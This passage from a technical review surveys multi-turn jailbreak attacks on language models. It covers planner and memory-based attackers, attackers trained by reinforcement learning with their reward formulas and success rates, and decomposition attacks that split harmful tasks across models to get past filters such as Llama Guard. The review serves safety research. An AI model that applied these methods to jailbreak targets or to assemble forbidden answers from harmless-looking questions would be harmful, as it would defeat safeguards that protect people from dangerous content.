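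The older attacks did much worse here than in their own papers. X-Teaming fell from 96.2% to 52% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ActorAttack from 84.5% to 28% on GPT-4o. Smaller budgets could explain some of this. So could the judge, which accepted a reply only if it gave actionable information. The gaps also depend on the requests used. On 60 requests from StrongReject, another benchmark, Mastermind averaged 91% across five targets, X-Teaming 82% and Crescendo 79%.

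To see what each part adds, Li, He and colleagues attacked GPT-5 on a sample of 50 objectives:

| Version of Mastermind | Share of objectives achieved |
|---|---|
| Executor only | 30% |
| With planner | 46% |
| With planner and controller | 56% |
| With planner, controller and strategy library | 66% |

The library adds ten points here, or five objectives. In a second test, which varied the library's size, the rate rose from about 36% with an empty library to 66% with the full one, a gain three times as large. It is not clear why the attacker scored 36% with an empty library in this test but 56% without a library in the first. The choice of planner model mattered at least as much. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with Llama 3.3 70B cut the rate on GPT-5 from about 65% to about 30%. There is better evidence that stored strategies carry over between targets. Mastermind collected all of them on one Llama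 model, yet achieved 93% of objectives on GPT-4o and 94% on DeepSeek V3, slightly more than the 92% on the Llama model itself.

Existing defences did little to stop X-Teaming. Across five targets, safety reminders in the system prompt and in the last message lowered the average attack success rate from 92% to 80%. Llama Guard 4, which checked the whole conversation before each message went to the target, lowered it to 87%.

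### Reject, Remember, Retry: remembering what failed

The second kind of memory concerns failures within one attack. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask what an attacker needs to remember when it deletes a failed message from the target's history. Their system, R³, gives the attacker a short summary instead of the transcript. A separate model maintains the summary, which records what the attacker has tried, what the target has disclosed, why attempts failed and which directions remain open.

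After each reply, a judge returns a success flag, a risk score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. R³ accepts the turn only if its score beats the highest accepted so far. Otherwise, R³ deletes the exchange from the target's history but records it in the summary, so the target no longer sees its own refusal and the attacker still has a record of what caused it. After ten rejections, R³ accepts the next turn whatever its score.

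Novikova and colleagues compared R³ with Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack, but not with X-Teaming, and limited each run to 20 messages, including deleted ones. The targets were older GPT-4, Claude and Llama-3 models, and the objectives were the 15 Crescendo tasks and 90 from HarmBench. On the HarmBench sample, R³ achieved more objectives in five runs than any rival on each of the six targets. On GPT-4o, it achieved 24.4% of objectives in one run of 20 messages. The best rival achieved 15.6% with five runs and 100 messages, so R³'s lead didn't come from extra attempts. All the rates are low compared with those in the other papers, probably because the judge was different and the attacker models were weaker.

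They then removed parts of the system, with the following results averaged over two pairings of benchmark and target:

| Version of R³ | Share of objectives achieved in five runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51.1% |
| Full transcript instead of a summary, plus the reasons for rejections | 48.3% |
| Full transcript, with no record of rejections | 36.1% |
| No rejections, so failed turns stay in the target's history | 35.6% |

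Deleting failed messages gained almost nothing when the attacker forgot them too. Most of the benefit came from telling the attacker why those messages had failed. The summary added only 2.8 points over a plain note of the reasons, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few tasks. It used fewer tokens, though. The idea of letting the attacker remember its failures is also older than the paper suggests. Novikova and colleagues describe Crescendo as giving the attacker the same shortened history as the target, but the published version of Crescendomation keeps a private record of refused messages. Their rebuilt Crescendo may therefore be weaker than the original.

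Once the target had begun to engage with the task, higher risk scores did little to predict whether the attack would later succeed. Runs whose best score reached the top band, 80 to 100, without a success went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs that peaked between 40 and 60. Part of the reason is R³'s rule that a reply must beat the earlier score, which is almost impossible when that score is already near the maximum. X-Teaming avoids this problem by accepting ties. The finding also raises doubts about Tempest, which ranks branches by their accumulated scores, although Novikova and colleagues tested only their own judge.

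Based on the ablation, they suggest a defence where providers could keep their own record or short summary of refused exchanges and make it available to the model or a monitor.

### Comparing the designs

The six systems make four decisions differently: what to plan, when to retry, when to change strategy and what to remember.

| System | Planned ahead | What triggers a retry | What triggers a change of strategy | What the attacker remembers |
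|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Only a list of techniques | Nothing; the next message responds to the refusal | The attacker's own reading of each reply | The current conversation |
| ActorAttack | The actor, the topics and every message | A refusal | An "I don't know" reply, or failure at the last turn | The current conversation |
| Tempest | Only a list of tactics | Nothing; it tries several messages at every turn | A low running score, which ends the branch | Disclosures and successful tactics from all branches |
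| X-Teaming | 50 plans, of which it uses ten by default | A score lower than the previous step's | No steps left (extend the plan) or no turns left (take the next plan) | The best attempt at each step of the current plan |
| Mastermind | Steps with expected replies | A reply that doesn't match the expected one | Repeated failed rewordings, or a failed conversation | Strategies that worked on earlier objectives |
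| R³ | Nothing | A score no higher than the best so far | No separate trigger; the attacker chooses from the updated summary | A summary that includes failures and their causes |

There is strong but not conclusive evidence that planning helps. ActorAttack's script works well without any feedback, and adding a planner gave Mastermind a 16-point gain in its GPT-5 test, the largest from any single component. But R³, which has no plan, beat ActorAttack by a wide margin at equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark treats such choices as interchangeable modules, so they can be compared.

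The evidence on memory is more limited, since it comes mainly from two papers that tested different things on different targets. Mastermind's library keeps only strategies from successful conversations, and R³ discards its summary at the end of each run, so neither system carries a record of failures from one objective to the next.

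## TROJail and its successors: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attackers described so far are mostly general-purpose models following written instructions. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained small models to attack, adjusting their weights according to which dialogues succeed. These attackers learn most of their tactics during training and can need little compute to run. TROJail's attacker, for example, has 3 billion parameters.

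### The attack as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the results and makes high-scoring actions more likely. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, set out how the attack loop fits this scheme:

- The state is what the attacker knows before turn t, namely the objective and the dialogue so far: s_t = (x, H_(t−1)). The target sees only the dialogue.
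- The action is the next message, q_t.
- The reward is the judge's score e_t for the target's reply. Park and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1 and give −1 when the attacker model, which has some safety training of its own, refuses to write an attack.
- The policy π_θ is the attacker model with weights θ. In each state it gives a probability to every possible next message.

The target's weights stay fixed, and its reply produces the next state. The return is the total reward over the dialogue, e_1 + γe_2 + γ²e_3 + ..., where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the attacker's weights θ to maximize the expected return, averaged over many objectives and the random variation in messages and replies. Park and colleagues set γ to 1, so all turns count equally. Other systems count only the final score.

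### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of these systems use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 to train mathematical reasoning. A raw score is a poor guide for training because objectives differ in difficulty. A score of 0.3 may be bad on an easy objective and excellent on a hard one. GRPO therefore runs the attacker several times on the same objective and compares the results. If G dialogues earn the rewards R_1 to R_G, the advantage of dialogue i is:

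A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose four dialogues earn 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first dialogue has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training makes the attacker's tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first dialogue more probable and those in the others less probable, by maximising:

J(θ) = average over tokens of min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

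Here ρ is the probability the updated model gives a token, divided by the token's probability when the attacker wrote it. Raising ρ for tokens in a good dialogue increases J only until ρ reaches 1+ε, which limits how much one batch of dialogues changes the model. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

If every dialogue in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This probably happens often early in training against a resistant target, when nearly every attack fails.

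### TROJail's rewards

Earlier methods such as Siren and MTSA trained attackers one turn at a time. They generated several candidate messages, ranked them by how harmful the target's immediate reply was, and trained the attacker to prefer the best. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TROJail* that this undervalues good openings because they draw harmless replies. A question about the history of swearing would rank low, even if the attack depended on it to get a profane paragraph at the end.

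TROJail instead rewards the whole trajectory by the score of its last reply. A dialogue ends when a reply's score passes a threshold or after five turns. All of the attacker's messages share the resulting advantage, so the opening question gets credit when the dialogue succeeds. But this reward is sparse, because the attacker gets one number for up to five messages and no indication of which ones helped.

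*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) searches for good dialogues by sampling several continuations at each turn and pruning the weak branches, an approach similar to Tempest's during an attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for signals that appear before the end of the dialogue. In one test, they inserted messages of six levels of harmfulness at the start or in the middle of existing attack dialogues. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average final score, while the most harmful ones lowered it well below its original level. In another test, the replies grew steadily closer in meaning to the objective in successful dialogues but not in failed ones. The judge's harmfulness score jumped only at the last turn, so it was much less informative before then.

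They turned these findings into two process rewards, which score the individual turns:

- h1_t = 0 if the target refuses at turn t, and e_t otherwise.
- h2_t = (t/T) · cos(x, r_t), where T is the length of the dialogue and cos is the similarity in meaning between the objective and the reply. The factor t/T makes closeness count for more in later turns.

The reward h1, which Xiong and colleagues call an over-harm penalty, penalises refusals. A very harmful message still earns a high reward if it gets a harmful answer. The second reward resembles the similarity score in Chain of Attack, and warnings can distort it in the same way.

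TROJail adds the two rewards, standardises them across all turns in the group, and gives each message the total from its own turn onwards. It then adds this total, multiplied by a weight λ, to the advantage from the final score.

### TROJail's results

Xiong and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B attacker on AdvBench's 520 requests, separately against each of four open-weight targets with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested it on requests from HarmBench, StrongReject and JailbreakBench, after removing duplicates, with three attempts per request of up to five turns each. The table gives the average over all targets and benchmarks.

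| Attack | Share of objectives achieved |
|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, the best single-prompt attack | 63.6% |
| ActorAttack | 65.8% |
| MTSA, trained turn by turn | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 73.1% |
| GRPO with only the final score as reward | 81.4% |
| TROJail | 86.2% |

Training on whole dialogues accounts for most of TROJail's 13-point lead over X-Teaming. The process rewards add less than five points, and their effect varies a lot by target. On Gemma-2-9B, they raised the average success rate from 65.4% to 77.8%, and h1 contributed more than h2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was less than two points on every benchmark.

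The choice of training target also affected how well attackers transferred to other models. Attackers trained against Llama or Gemma, the more resistant models, averaged success rates of 82% and 85% on the other three targets. The attacker trained against Mistral-7B averaged only 56% on the others, although it did best on its own target. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training against a resistant model forces the attacker to find more general strategies. TROJail's success rate also kept rising when they allowed more turns than the five used in training, and levelled off at seven or eight.

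### Which turns earned the success

Plain GRPO gives every message in a successful dialogue the same credit, including messages that did nothing. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how common such messages are. They deleted one earlier exchange at a time from finished dialogues, sent the final message again and judged the new reply. In successful dialogues, 52.9% of the deletions made no difference to the outcome, and the other 47.1% made the attack fail. In failed dialogues, 5.9% of the deletions made the attack succeed.

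This test is informative but rough. The target's replies vary randomly, so an attack may fail on a second try even with nothing deleted. If either of two turns would be enough, deleting one at a time makes both look useless. The later messages were also written in response to the deleted exchange and may make less sense without it.

Their system, TRACE, turns the test into a training signal. For each turn t before the last, it computes the loss c_t, the original final score minus the score without that turn. It standardises the losses within the dialogue to get z_t, and converts them into multipliers:

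m_t = (1 − λ) + λ(T − 1) · exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

The sum runs over all turns before the last, and the last turn has a multiplier of 1. The multipliers average 1, so TRACE redistributes the credit without changing the total. The weight λ sets how far the credit departs from an equal split.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. The objective is a profane paragraph, and four dialogues earn the scores used earlier, so the successful one has an advantage of 1.73. With λ = 0.5, its four turns receive the following credit:

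| Turn | The attacker asks for | Final score without this turn | Loss | Multiplier | Uniform credit | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A history of swearing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Something about the weather | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | The history of one swear word | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | A paragraph using it | – | – | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

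With uniform credit, training reinforces the weather question as strongly as the question that made the attack work. Leave-one-out credit shifts most of the difference to turn 3. The weather question still gets some credit because λ keeps part of the uniform share. With λ = 1, its credit would fall to 0.4.

Deleting a turn from a failed dialogue usually changes nothing, so TRACE instead compares each message with what was typical at the same stage of successful attacks on the same target. It assigns a message more of the blame if the message is unusually harmful or harmless for that stage, or if its meaning is too far from the objective. An openly harmful first message and a harmless last one would therefore both receive larger penalties. TRACE also penalizes any turn that the target refuses.

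These penalties have to be tuned to the target because models react differently to an attacker's early mistakes. In He and colleagues' tests, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

The ablation is good evidence that credit matters, because the attacker, targets and judge stay the same throughout. With one attempt of up to five turns, the average success rate across three targets rose as follows:

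| Training signal | Share of objectives achieved |
|---|---|
| GRPO with uniform credit | 72.4% |
| Adding credit by turn in successful dialogues | 77.5% |
| Adding penalties by turn in failed dialogues | 81.6% |
| Adding the penalty for refusals (full TRACE) | 85.0% |

TRACE reached 87.1% when trained against two targets, compared with 70.0% for TROJail, which is the 25% relative improvement claimed in the abstract. The version of TRACE trained on one target beat TROJail by 15 percentage points. TROJail also did slightly worse than plain GRPO here, but slightly better in its own paper, so small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. He et al. also reuse the credit scores to train more resistant targets.

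### MJ: comparing the same turn across dialogues

TRACE needs extra replies from the target for every successful dialogue. Park and colleagues avoid this by comparing each turn with the same turn in the other dialogues of the group. Let R_t be the sum of the judge's scores from turn t to the end. MJ computes an immediate credit from the current score and a future credit from the scores still to come:

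- I_(i,t) = (e_(i,t) − mean of e_t) / std of e_t
- F_(i,t) = (R_(i,t+1) − mean of R_(t+1)) / std of R_(t+1)

The means and standard deviations are computed over the group. One version of MJ adds the two credits with a fixed weight on F. The other standardises R_t directly, so the group's statistics in effect determine the weights.

This fixes a different error from the one TRACE addresses. If the attacker succeeds on turn 1 and then goes off topic, a single total for the dialogue would reward the off-topic messages too. MJ does not credit a message for scores that came before it. But its credits differ between turns only when the judge's scores do, so it can miss the question about the weather in the example above. If the judge gave 0 to every reply before the last one in all four dialogues, the sum R_t would be 0.9 at every turn of the successful dialogue and 0.1 at every turn of the others.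 Both versions of MJ (with equal weights in the fixed one) would then give every turn of the successful dialogue a credit of 1.73, just as plain GRPO does.

With three attempts of up to five turns, MJ's two versions averaged attack success rates of 98.3% and 97.9%, compared with 86.2% for TROJail on the same four targets and three benchmarks. That lead is hard to attribute to better credit assignment alone, because Park and colleagues used a newer and larger attacker model, Qwen3-4B, and copied most of the results for competing methods from the TROJail paper. They also counted an attack as successful if it worked at any turn. When they counted only the last reply of a single attempt, the version with group-based weights scored 71.4% on its training target, Llama-3.1-8B.

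When trained against Llama, MJ's attacker also succeeded on only 1 to 4% of objectives on gpt-oss-20b, a much more resistant model, by this last-reply measure. Training against gpt-oss-20b itself raised the success rate to between 88% and 96%, but these results allowed three attempts and counted success at any turn.

### SEMA: planning without feedback

TROJail, TRACE and MJ all train closed-loop attackers. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains an open-loop attacker, which plans every message in advance. This leaves fewer possibilities to search in training, since the attacker doesn't have to choose a response to every possible reply.

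It also reduces the opportunity for intent drift, in which a dialogue moves from the harmful objective to something harmless, irrelevant or incoherent. For example, the target might deflect a question about breaking into a computer towards the ethics of hacking, and a closed-loop attacker that follows the reply can end up in a discussion that no model would refuse. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this failed attack as a success.

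Feng and colleagues show how large this error can be. On gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88% of AdvBench requests, but a judge that checked the content counted only 6.5% as successful. ActorAttack plans most of its messages in advance, so drift cannot come only from reading the target's replies, and a plan can be off-target from the start.

SEMA's training has two stages. The attacker model may refuse to write attacks or write them in the wrong format, so the researchers first start its output with the opening of a numbered list and let it continue. They fine-tune the model on the results without filtering them. They then train it with GRPO by running each plan against a target and rewarding the last reply:

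R = ½ · Alignment · (Risk + Detail)

GPT-4.1 mini scores three quantities from 0 to 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original objective, Risk measures how harmful it is, and Detail measures how specific it is. Because Alignment multiplies the rest, a harmful and detailed reply to the wrong question scores zero.

In the ablation, removing Alignment cut the average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the targets refused less often. Rewarding the attacker only for avoiding refusals taught it to ask entirely harmless questions, and both the refusal rate and the success rate were zero.

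With one attempt per objective, SEMA's attack success rate across three target models averaged 80.1% on AdvBench and 75.0% on HarmBench. Crescendo, the next-best multi-turn method, averaged about 40% on both. SEMA's attacker was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, but its success rates were highest against GPT-4.1 mini, at 83.3% on AdvBench and 79.8% on HarmBench.

SEMA's messages also transferred well when the researchers sent them unchanged to another model. Of the plans that succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B, 92.6% also worked on GPT-4.1 mini with AdvBench objectives and 88.6% with HarmBench objectives. These figures exclude plans that failed on the first model, so they probably overrepresent easy objectives. Transfer to gpt-oss-20b was weaker, with SEMA achieving 15% or 39% of the HarmBench objectives, depending on the judge.

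### What feedback adds

SEMA's success shows that an attacker can do without feedback on many targets if its training has taught it plans that most models accept, but feedback might still help. The same group tested this in *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the reward but let the attacker read each reply before writing the next message. The attacker also decides when it has succeeded, so it needs no judge during the attack.

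This second ability was difficult to train. Under ordinary GRPO, the attacker soon either always stopped after one message or never stopped. If no dialogue in a group contains a decision to stop, GRPO cannot reinforce stopping, however large the reward for it would be. Feng and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the attacker on dialogues labelled with the correct decisions. During reinforcement learning, they added a separate loss that compares each decision to continue or stop with the correct one for the target's last reply.

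They then compared attackers trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, using one attempt per HarmBench objective and counting only the final reply:

| Attacker | Reads replies? | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | No | 73.0% | 80.5% | 62.9% | 43.4% |
| TROJail | Yes | 61.6% | 34.6% | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| TRACE | Yes | 77.4% | 79.9% | 57.9% | 30.2% |
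| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 77.4% | 90.6% | 80.5% | 66.7% |

Feedback from the target's replies improved SEMA-Auto by about four points on the training target and 23 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which suggests that feedback matters most when the target differs from the one in training. SEMA-Auto also needed fewer messages, averaging 2.7 turns on AdvBench, while SEMA always used seven. But TRACE and TROJail also read replies and did worse than SEMA on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so an attacker with feedback can still learn a strategy that works mainly on its training target.

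Part of TROJail's and TRACE's difficulty may be that they learned to succeed under a particular judge. HarmBench's classifier determines when their dialogues have succeeded, and it also scored the results in the table. On AdvBench, which was scored by a different judge, TROJail achieved only 33.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and TRACE 62.9%, although both had trained on AdvBench requests. With the same target, SEMA and SEMA-Auto did about as well on AdvBench as on HarmBench, or better. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

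Attackers trained on Llama did poorly against newer, more heavily protected models, so Feng and colleagues trained them directly against each of those models. With one attempt each, SEMA-Auto then achieved 66.0% of HarmBench objectives on Claude Haiku 4.5, 53.5% on GPT-5.4 and 38.4% on GPT-6 Astra. SEMA reached 54.1%, 40.9% and 26.4% on the same models. Attacks without training did far worse, with Crescendo at 14.5%, 9.4% and 3.8%. Ten attempts raised SEMA-Auto's rate to 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.8% on GPT-5.4.

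These results are more worrying than high scores on small open-weight models, but the attacker must hold many harmful conversations with the commercial model during training, which gives the provider a chance to notice. Training does not always work, either. TRACE reached only 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra after training against it.

### PsychJail and the range of tactics

The trained attackers above don't state which tactic they are using. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, makes the attacker choose one explicitly at each turn. The attacker first writes an analysis of how the target reacted to the last attempt, then names a tactic from a list of 40 persuasion techniques, such as storytelling or logical appeal, and finally writes the message, which is the only part the target sees. Two outside models agreed that 85.7% of sampled messages used the tactic the attacker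 had named.

PsychJail reports an average success rate of 87.3%, only about one point above the rate it lists for TROJail, so naming tactics seems to help analysis more than attack strength. Storytelling and logical appeals succeeded most often, while commitment and relationship tactics had a noticeable effect only on Mistral-7B. Because the attacker chose its own tactics, these rates do not show how well each tactic would work under controlled conditions.

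Its reward divides the score at turn t by t, which makes early success more valuable. The attacker's median success came on its first message, and it achieved 63% to 71% of objectives on that message, depending on the target. MJ's successes also came early, at turn 1.67 on average. These attackers therefore often work more like methods that write one good prompt than like Crescendo, which escalates gradually. Extra turns still help on harder objectives, and SEMA-Auto took more turns on objectives that fewer targets would answer.

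Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of attacks. PsychJail's attacker never used 13 of its 40 techniques. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. The variety of the attacks fell to between 61% and 63% of its original level, while their success rate continued to rise. A developer who uses such an attacker for testing may therefore find one weakness reliably and miss others.

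## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions

Nearly all the attacks described so far end with the target model writing the forbidden answer. In a decomposition attack, the attacker instead asks several harmless-looking questions and assembles the answer elsewhere from the replies.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, contrast decomposition with escalation, where an output filter could still block the final reply. With decomposition, each reply is something a legitimate user might want. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give a harmless parallel. Someone building a robot could ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and a person who saw only one of these questions could not guess the project.

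### A formal definition

Let T be the harmful objective and T_1 to T_k its parts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set two conditions: the parts together are enough to accomplish T, and no part is enough alone. The attacker turns each part into a question q_i and asks it in a fresh conversation. The target's reply is r_i ~ M(· | q_i), which differs from the attack loop described earlier in that there is no history H. A combining step C then produces the final answer:

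z = C(r_1, ..., r_k)

A person or a second language model can combine the target's replies. The attack succeeds if the combined output z fulfils the harmful task T, so a judge that reads only the target's replies will miss it.

In the simplest version the attacker writes all the questions in advance. In the adaptive version each answer helps to decide the next question. Glukhov and colleagues automate it as follows:

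1. The attacker model reads the objective and its notes, which start empty, and writes several questions that make sense on their own.
2. The target answers each question, behind whatever filters its provider uses.
3. The attacker model extracts anything useful from the replies and adds it to the notes.
4. After a set number of rounds, the attacker model answers the original question from its notes.

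Crescendo also adapts to replies, but mainly to learn how far the target will go, whereas an attacker who splits up a task needs to know which information is still missing.

Under this definition, the attacker must split up a task it cannot do itself and combine the replies correctly. Critics of this line of research doubt that an unskilled attacker can do either.

### Combinations of safe models

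In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a weak model produce the final result and, in some experiments, split the task as well. They observe that many malicious tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A frontier model can do the difficult work but refuses the harmful work, which a weak open-weight model will attempt. The weak model can't do the difficult work, so each model may look safe when a developer tests it alone.

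In their formal version, the attacker has a set of models and a test r that returns 1 for an output with the desired malicious property. At each step, the attacker reads the earlier prompts and outputs, then chooses a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if any output passes the test within N steps.

Their main experiment used code with a deliberate security flaw, the kind an attacker might slip into a shared software project. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 tasks. The attacker asked a Claude 3 model for secure code, without mentioning the flaw, and then had a weak model edit the flaw in. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of the tasks.

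| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split in two | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The third column shows that splitting the task did little by itself. The gain came from giving the harmless part to a better model. Llama 2 70B gained the most, and Jones and colleagues emphasise that result. Mixtral gained only six points. Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, helped Llama 2 70B almost as much as Opus did (39.0% against 42.7%), so solving these problems probably did not require a frontier model's full ability.

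Image models gave a similar result. DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person in a described scene, and a version of Stable Diffusion edited the picture to add nudity. The combination succeeded on 14% to 54% of prompts, depending on the type of scene, while neither model alone exceeded 12%.

In both of these experiments, the researchers split the task themselves. Some tasks have no obvious split, so Jones and colleagues also automated this step. The weak model invented three harmless tasks related to the malicious one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Opus. This version only loosely fits the definition above, because the frontier model's replies are worked examples rather than pieces of the final answer.

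These results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. GPT-4 judged the code by reading it, and a language model wrote the tasks. The researchers tried only weak jailbreaks on the frontier models and expected stronger ones to work better than combining models on some tasks. But the argument doesn't depend on the numbers. The frontier model did what its developer wanted, so better refusal training would not have stopped the attack.

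### Measuring leaked information

Counting forbidden replies doesn't measure the danger of an attack in which no single reply is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the attacker learns. Most jailbreakers are what they call security adversaries, who succeed if the target produces an output from a forbidden set. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident in the answer to a forbidden question.

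For a multiple-choice question q with correct answer a*, let p(a* | q) be the probability that the attacker model gives the correct answer before the attack. Let p(a* | h, q) be the probability afterwards, when it also has its notes h. The impermissible information leakage is:

IIL = p(a* | h, q) · log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

The logarithm measures the relative increase in confidence, and the factor in front gives little weight to increases that leave the attacker unsure. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02. Going from a blind guess among four options to certainty gives a leakage of 1.39.

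They tested this on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The classifier Llama Guard 3 had flagged all of these questions as unsafe, and it also filtered messages to and from the target, Llama-3.1-70B. With Mistral-7B as the attacker model and six sub-questions, average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak method PAIR. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, but the difference was not statistically significant. Decomposition also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per biology attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

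The measure also leads to a definition of safety, which requires a provider to keep the expected leakage within a limit ε for every attacker and every question. A provider can do this by giving the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the worst-case leakage. If a single reply could leak 1.4 and the provider tolerates 0.14, t is 0.1 and nine replies in ten are empty. Legitimate users would lose the same share of the model's usefulness wherever the rule applied. Splitting the task makes the tradeoff worse, because k questions can together leak k times ε, or more if the answers depend on one another. The rule is a mathematical illustration, since a provider can't know what every attacker already believes, but it shows why a defence based on withholding information would make the model much less useful to honest users.

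### Do harmless pieces help someone who lacks the skill?

Critics can object that answers to harmless-looking questions help attackers little, because a skilled attacker hardly needs them and an unskilled one can't assemble them. Testing this objection requires tasks that the attacker can't already do, which the early studies mostly lacked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, also point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues, and that frontier models almost always answer WMDP questions directly. Attackers have no reason to split requests that a model will answer whole.

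Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the share of malicious tasks that an attack completes minus the share that a weak, unrestricted model completes alone:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T stands for a set of tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidates for one such set by making WMDP questions harder and more harmful. A question was kept only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of several thousand candidates, 50 biology questions passed. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions and combined the replies, and every attack could call the target up to twelve times per question.

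| Target | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best single-prompt jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 81.2% |

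Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48.3% of the sub-questions. Jailbreaks did as well as decomposition or better on the most permissive models.

The raw rates somewhat overstate how well decomposition works. The questions are multiple-choice, so the weak model can guess even when it has learned nothing, while a refused jailbreak scores zero. Qwen alone scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the uplift from GPT-5 is roughly 25 points, not 50. But guessing doesn't explain decomposition's whole lead. If Crescendo's attacker had also guessed on every question it missed, its rate on GPT-5 would have risen only to about 35%.

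Uplift also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-235B, the larger model answered 73% of the questions correctly on its own. Querying GPT-5 added nothing to that score, and querying Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 and 47 points from the same two targets, but mainly because it refused many questions and so scored only 34% on its own. An attacker could remove those refusals by fine-tuning, so these gains are probably overstated. The researchers had chosen the questions to be too hard for smaller models, so harder ones might show more uplift for Qwen3-235B.

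The objection therefore holds for attackers whose own model is nearly as capable as the target, but not for the weak attacker, which scored close to chance on its own and got about half the questions right with GPT-5's help. A model can also learn to split tasks without training on harmful material. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen on 700 example decompositions of ordinary exam questions, and its attacks improved against most targets. The trained model was no better at answering the questions without a strong target.

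Liao and colleagues tested different target models against the same attacker, an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The attacker split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and combined the target's answers, and four language models judged which target's answers had helped more. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger targets tended to help more. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the sub-questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers compared well, so a partial refusal can still give the attacker useful information.

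They also offer a theorem. Let R be the probability that the combined answer is forbidden, and R* the same probability if the target reproduced the patterns in its training data perfectly. Then:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

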